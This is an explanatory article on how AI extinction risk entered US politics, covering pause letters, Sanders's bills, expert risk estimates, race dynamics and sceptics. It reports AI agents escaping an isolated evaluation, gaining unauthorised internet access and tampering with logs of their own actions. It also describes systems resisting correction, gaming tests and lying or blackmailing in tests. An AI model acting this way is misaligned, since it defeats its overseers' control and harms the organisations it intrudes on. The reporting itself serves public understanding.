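# AI extinction risk in national politics and the calls for international agreement

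## What extinction risk from AI means and how it reached politics

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems kill all humans. The wider term, existential risk, also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. The worry predates the technology. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the loss of control over machines in a posthumously published piece that cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

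National politicians took up the issue much later. In 2023, researchers and company heads signed two short public statements, calling for a pause in AI training in one and explicitly naming extinction in the other. By December 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator from Vermont, was calling AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. He had also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields.

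### The argument that politicians repeat

Sanders told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI smarter than people "could escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He was making three claims, and a listener may well accept one and doubt another.

The first is that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people. Few dispute this, since the companies say so themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that the companies describe their own success as carrying "a good chance that human life ends", and he compared their work to Russian roulette. It is less certain that they can succeed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the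 dangers of advanced technology, conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it might be wrong to expect such systems soon. That doubt is weaker now because the models have improved so much since then.

The second claim is that nobody can yet guarantee what such a system will aim at. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it against examples and scores until the results look right, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In this argument, a "goal" is the outcome the system's behaviour keeps pushing towards, and training may instil a slightly different goal from the one intended. For instance, a coding system that earns its score by passing tests may learn to get tests passed rather than to write good software. Researchers call this mismatch misalignment, and a system can be misaligned even if it behaves well during evaluation.

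The next step in the argument is that misalignment is only a nuisance in a weak system, because someone can notice it and switch the system off or retrain it. But a system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it keeps running and keeps its resources, so one that plans well enough may treat its own correction as an obstacle, even without malice. If it also plans better than its operators, they may not be able to stop it.

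The argument for extinction risk from AI is largely a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and many co-authors, names three conditions that must all be present before control fails: the capability to undermine it, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives the opportunity. In February 2026 the report judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and it found experts widely split on how likely that outcome was. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, expresses slightly more concern. It records that today's systems do use limited control-undermining capabilities in certain scenarios, but describes the evidence as bearing on component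 capabilities and not on full loss of control.

Some people who accept most of the steps still reject the roulette comparison. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the probability of disaster is not fixed or random, because it depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern it. Russell and Amodei disagree about the second claim, which concerns whether developers can learn to secure a system's goals before they can no longer correct it. Others reject the whole argument. In September 2026, Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as a recurring panic, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

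### Four harms that speeches run together

Loss of control and extinction are different outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts that definition and adds that even irreversible cases will not always end in extinction or catastrophe, because some would leave humanity alive but marginal. People can also lose control without an AI system taking power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause this, without any machine gaining control, and the Singapore document includes scenarios in which people passively cede it.

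Misuse is a separate risk, in which the system does what its user asks and the danger comes from the user, who might attack computer networks or design a pathogen. Misuse could in principle kill enormous numbers of people even if every system remained under someone's control. Job loss requires neither a malfunction nor malicious intent, since it can result from an employer buying a system that works as intended.

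Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as separate risks. Sanders's speech, by contrast, treated jobs, privacy, children's well-being, democracy and human survival as parts of one emergency. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal unveiled in autumn 2025, also groups different harms together. It covers "adverse AI incidents", a term that includes loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and erosion of civil liberties, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

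Treating AI's different harms as one problem helps to build a coalition, but it makes it harder to see which remedy suits which harm. A halt to training larger models might reduce the danger of losing control of them, but it would do little for workers who have already lost their jobs to existing products.

### The two texts of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols. Systems already on the market could stay there.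 The institute suggested setting a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which training runs the pause covered.

Bengio and Russell signed, as did the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The number of signatures had reached 27,565 by 5 May 2023. The institute admitted that some names on the early list were malicious entries, and it tightened its checks.

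*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that the laboratories carried on training. Governments were not ready to force them to stop. In the week the letter became news, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the United Kingdom was promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", while the European Union was still negotiating its AI rules. In September 2026, Amodei objected to the timing. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, so the laboratories would have had little to do with the extra months.

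The second text, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It asks for nothing more specific, which may explain who was willing to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed, though none of them is among the March letter's prominent signatories. So did Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with him, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. Yi Zeng signed again, along with other professors at Chinese universities. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

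The warning immediately drew suspicion. The Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since a company that calls its product dangerous also calls it powerful. The signatures cannot settle that question, but they gave politicians a sentence about extinction that AI developers themselves had endorsed.

### Pause, ban and pacing

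A pause is a temporary halt to developing advanced AI until some stated condition is met. In the March letter, the condition was mainly that a set period of time had passed. A ban prohibits building a whole class of system and has no end date unless one is specified. The Future of Life Institute moved from calling for a pause to calling for a ban in October 2025, when its *Statement on Superintelligence* proposed a prohibition lasting until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

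Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department is fully staffed and has set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Pacing means slowing frontier development, the work on the most capable general models of the day, through waiting periods, thresholds or audits, without stopping it. The word comes from Amodei's essays, and in November 2026 he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Some reports confuse pacing with a pause. Common Dreams wrote that Anthropic was "halting development" of its most advanced models, when the company had delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, considers the distinction very important. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how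 much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likened pacing to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when in his view the driver should stop the car.

### Why one country may not be enough

An uncontrolled AI system could do harm far beyond the country that built it, so a state that restrains only its own companies remains exposed to systems built elsewhere. It may also fear falling behind. Amodei's first reason against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Sanders's bill tries to address this problem by directing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

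A simple example shows what an agreement would have to do. Two countries each choose to hold back or to race. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other country's are symmetric. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 in case A, 2 in case B | 1 |

In case A, if the other country holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore races whatever it expects its rival to do, and both get 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting the rival doesn't change the choice. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 1, so racing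 is better by exactly 1 even if the country is certain its rival will hold back. Only enforcement changes the choice, which here means a penalty of more than 1 for racing.

In case B, racing alone is worth only 2, because an uncontrolled system harms its builder too. Holding back is now the better reply to a rival that holds back (3 against 2), but racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. Racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, and holding back is worth more once *q* is above one half. Verification, meaning the ways parties check that others keep an agreement, may then be enough, since it only has to raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back above one half. The worse a race would be for both, the less confidence they need. If mutual racing were worth 0.25 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to one fifth.

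Researchers have argued for each case. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone loses on that measure. But the formula has no term for the damage a system might do to its own builder, so it cannot produce case B. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers of a race to superintelligence make it a trust dilemma, as in case B, and that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-played races between states and firms, reports that the best outcomes depended on years of trust-building and on treaties with rigorous verification.

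The disagreement about treaties therefore comes partly from the earlier disagreement about control. A government that expects the winner of the race to control the AI it builds is in case A, and will want penalties before it signs any treaty. A government that expects even the winner to lose control is in case B. If two governments disagree about which case they are in, the one that sees case A will race, and the other will have no good reason to hold back.

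### From the summer of 2026 to December

The political debate changed because AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed such incidents in July and August 2026. Google acknowledged similar cases in September, according to the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

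The main turning points up to December 2026 are these:

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes the letter asking for a six-month pause.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- Autumn 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal unveil a bill for mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models.
- October 2025: The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition.
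- 21 July 2026: OpenAI announces that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.
- 23 and 24 September 2026: Sanders introduces the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduces it in the House. Neither bill has become law.
- Late September 2026: The White House announces an incident hotline with China, and six technology chief executives sign a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump.
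- November 2026: Democrats win back Congress in the midterm elections, with control to pass in January.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces Anthropic's training delay and proposes principles for legislation.
- 2 December 2026: Sanders calls AI a national emergency and plans to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress.

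## What researchers say about the probability

Politicians who warn of extinction often cite a probability, and the best known is Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%. Because there are no past cases to count, such estimates come from one person's judgement, a survey of many people's judgements, or a model whose assumptions someone chose. Two people who both say 10% may also mean different outcomes over different periods.

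### The figures that politicians quote

Hinton gave his range, a personal judgement, on BBC radio in December 2024, and press reports took it to mean extinction within thirty years. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills all humans, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. The newer figure is more pessimistic than the older one, because if the risk stayed at 10% per decade, it would come to 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³).

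Hinton also appears at 50% in a list that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes from Wikipedia. He has described the higher number as his own impression, and the lower one as what remains after he allows for colleagues who see less danger. The same list, which is supposed to cover extinction through loss of control, puts Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, with a note that this includes misuse. Amodei's estimate was broader still, covering the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which humanity could survive.

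Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, puts the chance that a race to human-level AI ends in loss of control above 90%. He gave this estimate after he and three students published experiments in 2025 in which a weaker AI system had to supervise a stronger one in four games, including a debate and a hunt for hidden flaws in computer code. When the gap in skill was large, the supervisor succeeded about half the time in the debate and less than 15% of the time in the other three games. The experiments tested one method of supervision, and Tegmark relied on his own judgement to get from those results to 90%. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, also puts the risk above Hinton's range.

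People who work on AI safety added their own estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no number.

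| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction | About 30 years | None |
| Hinton, 2026 | 10% | Extinction | 10 years | None |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Civilisation-scale catastrophe, including misuse | None | None |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | 10 years | None |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None | None |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
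| Tegmark | Over 90% | Loss of control | None | A race to human-level AI |

Williams may be less pessimistic than he looks in the table. Someone who expects governments to act could accept his 70% estimate and still think extinction unlikely.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The October 2023 round, documented in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a time limit. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before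 and After a Public Event* (2026).

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

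The mean is so far above the median because a few people give very high answers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 10, 25, 30 and 80%, invented numbers whose median and mean are close to the survey's. The median is the fifth answer, 10%. The mean is 162 divided by 9, or 18%, and the 80% answer supplies almost half of that total. If that researcher had said 35%, the mean would be 13% and the median would still be 10%. A headline reporting that "the average researcher" puts the risk at 18% would misdescribe six of the nine, who answered 10% or less.

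The wording of the question also affects the results. In 2023 AI Impacts asked another group how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 10% for that question, double the median for the question about AI advances in general. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Mentioning control may have made respondents think of a particular scenario.

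Phrasing has a larger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. The two questions are nearly the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If researchers' dates depend this much on phrasing, there is little reason to treat their estimates of the consequences as precise to within a few per cent.

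Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized January 2024 headlines that presented the survey's 5% median as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, because the question also covered outcomes in which people survived but lost power. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace replied that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the surveys' method, and conceded that her group's write-up of the 2022 survey had been terse.

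Non-response is harder to answer. About 760 people gave a probability of 10% or more in the 2024 survey, or roughly 4% of those AI Impacts invited, and the views of those who did not reply are unknown. The survey probably also under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, who now publish less in the six venues. Self-selection can shift such results considerably. An audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the question before a public event on AI risk, gave a mean of 50.5%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the self-selected audience among the likely reasons.

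Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer matched the median in the latest survey of researchers, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published polls. A chatbot's estimate may therefore not be independent evidence for the survey's result.

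### Forecasters and risk specialists

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament comparing AI experts with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century near 3%, but that was the median for the AI experts only. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.1% for the superforecasters. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but this hardly narrowed the gap.

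It is unclear whose estimates to trust, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years and nobody has a track record on extinction. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the superforecasters gave an average 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems did so in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt both groups' confidence about AI capabilities, but it does not show that the experts are right about extinction.

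The institute's later work shows how such figures can be misinterpreted. It asked its expert panel what share of panel members would eventually say that the world resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. It changed the wording after criticism, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. An estimate of what other experts will say may be a good guide to the probability of an event, but the two are different quantities.

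*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives another 10% figure. It asked 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years, to rate 24 risks. In three rounds in late 2025, they gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. They judged each of 18 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, IDM reports. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that caused losses that large would count even if nobody died, so a politician who quotes this 10% beside Hinton's is comparing very different events.

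### Loss of control and the intelligence explosion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no percentage of its own for loss of control, and judged that AI systems as of February 2026 were not capable of it. Some experts consider loss of control implausible and others consider it likely. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to resist control, and what access people will give them. The report also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

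The report came out before the break-ins of summer 2026. The best documented of these, at Hugging Face, is relevant to part of the report's judgement. Some 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cyber evaluation. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and tried to tamper with records of their own actions, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Systems can therefore get out of a test environment, but Chan and colleagues attribute the possibility of staying beyond their operators' reach to more capable systems than these.

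Politicians who warn about AI that builds its own successors cite a September 2026 paper by 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It concentrates on software because a company can deploy a better program almost at once, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

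The mechanism is a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 5 × 10⁵ tokens that correspond to a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes AI systems as good as human experts that cost no more to run than today's. By comparison, the leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

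A huge workforce would not be enough if new ideas became harder to find at the same pace. Chan and colleagues write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, and assume that

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

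Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The uncertainty is large enough to reverse that result. In two of the three areas, the 90% intervals for *r* extend below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other. If λ were 0.81 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be about 0.8, and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last. Chan and colleagues point out that the data come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so the estimates may attribute some hardware gains to software. If research experiments must grow along with the models, the limited data suggest that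 software alone could not set off an explosion. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*.

The paper concludes that runaway AI progress is possible, and that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start it, though newer systems are probably getting close. It cites Anthropic's figures, which show that in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development largely on its own, with people overseeing it only in broad terms, and that by August the share was 26%. As people do less of the research, they may fail to notice faults, and misaligned systems may pass those faults to their successors. The resulting loss of control could lead "at the extreme" to humanity's marginalisation or extinction. Politicians can fairly cite the paper for the possibility of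 runaway progress, but it gives no probability of extinction.

### The case against extinction risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest sceptical case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, which was transformative but took decades to spread because factories and offices had to reorganise around it. In their view, once a capable system has been invented, companies must still build products with it, and hospitals, courts and power grid operators must come to trust those products, which happens slowly in dangerous settings. They argue that a system that keeps misreading its instructions would fail in small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that people decide what a system can access, however intelligent it is, and can limit the damage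 with monitoring, access controls and circuit breakers without first solving the problem of its goals.

The best reply is that AI companies are the first to use their own AI. A developer can hand its research to AI without waiting for other industries to adopt it, so slow adoption in the wider economy would not slow the loop that Chan and colleagues describe. The Hugging Face agents also obtained access that nobody had granted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was a failure of ordinary computer security, which has ordinary remedies, but the incident cannot settle whether those remedies would hold against much stronger systems. Chan and colleagues concede part of the sceptics' case. They write that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

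Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts the premise. He argues that making language models larger will not produce superintelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. He also argues that a wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers can build future machines around objectives and limits they choose.

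LeCun may be right about language models, but that may not delay the risk for long, because Chan and colleagues expect automated researchers to look for new approaches to AI, among other software advances. The usual argument for extinction risk applies even to a system with no wish to dominate, as long as it pursues some other goal and is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off. LeCun and Hinton mainly disagree about whether engineers will know how to specify safe objectives in time.

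Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the 2023 pause letter, regards present systems as unreliable and expects people to do serious harm with them. But he thinks literal extinction is unlikely, because people live all over the world and are hard to eliminate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because some populations depend little on modern infrastructure and others could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors.

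Hinton suggested an engineered virus, one of several routes to extinction he listed on *Newsnight*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also allows that extinction could happen without any earlier collapse. Still, Marcus's point is a reason to consider extinction less likely relative to catastrophe, and politicians who use the two words interchangeably have no answer to it. It is a weaker argument against existential risk in the wider sense, which includes outcomes people could survive.

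Other critics worry about how talk of extinction affects politics. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that attention should go to harms already taking place, such as worker exploitation, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms. On this view, legislators have limited time, and focusing on a hypothetical catastrophe lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while regulators neglect the companies' current conduct.

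Researchers seem able to worry about both extinction and present harms. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. The two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. Experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This answers the claim about public concern, but it does not show how a legislature divides its time, which was the critics' main complaint.

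### What the numbers can support

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the published probabilities, including every figure above, too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a physicist can calculate some risks from a well-tested theory, but extinction from AI has no past cases and no such theory. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reaches a similar view from the spread of answers in the December 2024 survey. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, so he concludes that the field has no consensus a layman could defer to.

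One of Hanania's readers replied that chances of 2% and 17% would call for much the same policy, since both are far too high. A similar argument, made at a Capitol panel in April 2026, is that even a 10% chance would be intolerable. These arguments don't require an exact estimate, only one above some low threshold. The surveys are good evidence that many people who publish AI research consider the risk more than negligible, but they don't reliably show how large it is. Even the doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 may exaggerate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift among those near the middle can move the median from 5% to 10%.

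Low estimates need the same care. Another reader of Hanania's essay observed that optimistic forecasters may be assuming governments will restrain AI before it becomes dangerous. If so, their low estimates are not a reason to forgo regulation, because those estimates depend on governments acting.

A legislature can't decide what to do from a probability alone. The 2024 survey asked respondents which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a slower pace and 34% a faster one.

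## Bernie Sanders: from jobs to human survival

Bernie Sanders first took up AI as a labour issue. In autumn 2025, as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, he released a report which found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. By December 2026 he was telling the Senate that his greatest concern was the future of the human race. He still raised his earlier concerns, which filled most of his speeches for much of 2026.

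### Loss of control moves up the list

In late 2025, Sanders published *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* in the Guardian, listing questions he wanted Congress to answer. He began with who should be in charge of the changes AI brings, then turned to jobs, democracy, privacy, friendship, the environment and war. His last question was whether AI threatened human control of the planet. He introduced it by citing HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had recently held a public discussion. Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people, and Sanders asked whether humans might then lose control. In an interview from the same period, reported by The Independent, he asked how people would feed their families if there were no jobs.

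In his Senate speech of 25 February 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders mentioned loss of control near the start but spent far longer on work. He quoted Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Dario Amodei on machines replacing labour, asked whether such people might be exaggerating, and answered "Perhaps". On what he called the existential threat, he admitted that he had failed physics in college and relayed what experts had told him, which was that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion (10^27) calculations and that the people who build these systems acknowledge they do not fully understand how the systems make decisions. He said that AI could already lie, cheat and blackmail, and asked what it would be able to do in ten years.

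On 24 March, the evening before he introduced a bill to halt data centre construction, Sanders twice asked senators whether AI posed an existential risk to humanity's survival and quoted Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, according to the Congressional Record. He now concluded from the same examples of lying and blackmail that "we already are beginning to lose control of AI". That went beyond the evidence of the time. A system that lies in a test has not escaped its developers' control, and the *International AI Safety Report* had judged the month before that current systems were not yet capable of causing such a loss of control.

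### The data centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on 25 March 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill opens with findings, which give the sponsors' reasons for it. Ten of these cite warnings and plans from prominent people, mostly about jobs, wealth or surveillance, and Hinton's estimate is the ninth. A second group cites calls to slow down, including the March 2023 pause letter and the October 2025 statement against superintelligence.

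If the bill became law, nobody could build a new AI data centre or upgrade an existing one. The definition covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site with a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts that can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid. Companies could keep running existing centres and training new models in them. The moratorium would therefore limit the growth of computing power without forbidding any particular training run. It would do less against the software-driven acceleration that Hinton and his 21 co-authors described in September, since better software does not always require new data centres.

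Only Congress could lift the moratorium, by passing one or more laws that expressly ended it and that ensured all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them and to spread the companies' wealth.
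- New data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities approve.

Even if researchers solved the control problem tomorrow, construction would still have to wait for laws on union labour and household electricity bills. That makes sense as a bargaining position for someone who considers all these harms urgent, but it is a poor fit for the extinction argument alone. The reporting rules also fit that argument poorly. The energy secretary would publish quarterly figures on each data centre's water, energy, noise, wages and much else, but the required list does not include which models a company trains there or how much computation it uses.

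The bill's export rule addresses the worry that other countries would carry on during an American moratorium. From the day of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to block exports of chips, and of computers and other equipment containing them, for AI data centres or large-scale AI work in any country without laws "comparable" to those that would lift the moratorium. The bill does not define "comparable". The United States would fail the test at enactment, since Congress has not passed those laws, and an ally with strict safety reviews but no rules on sharing AI wealth might fail it too. The rule would not affect chips that a country makes without American technology.

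*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a race to be first to "build an AI that destroys the planet". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the Democratic representative from New York who announced the bill with Sanders, focused on surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. The two sponsors could support the same moratorium for largely different reasons.

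### The April panel at the Capitol

On 29 April 2026 Sanders held a livestreamed panel of about 75 minutes devoted to the risk of human extinction from AI. Max Tegmark and David Krueger spoke alongside two scientists who joined online from China. One was Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who had signed both 2023 statements. The other was Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

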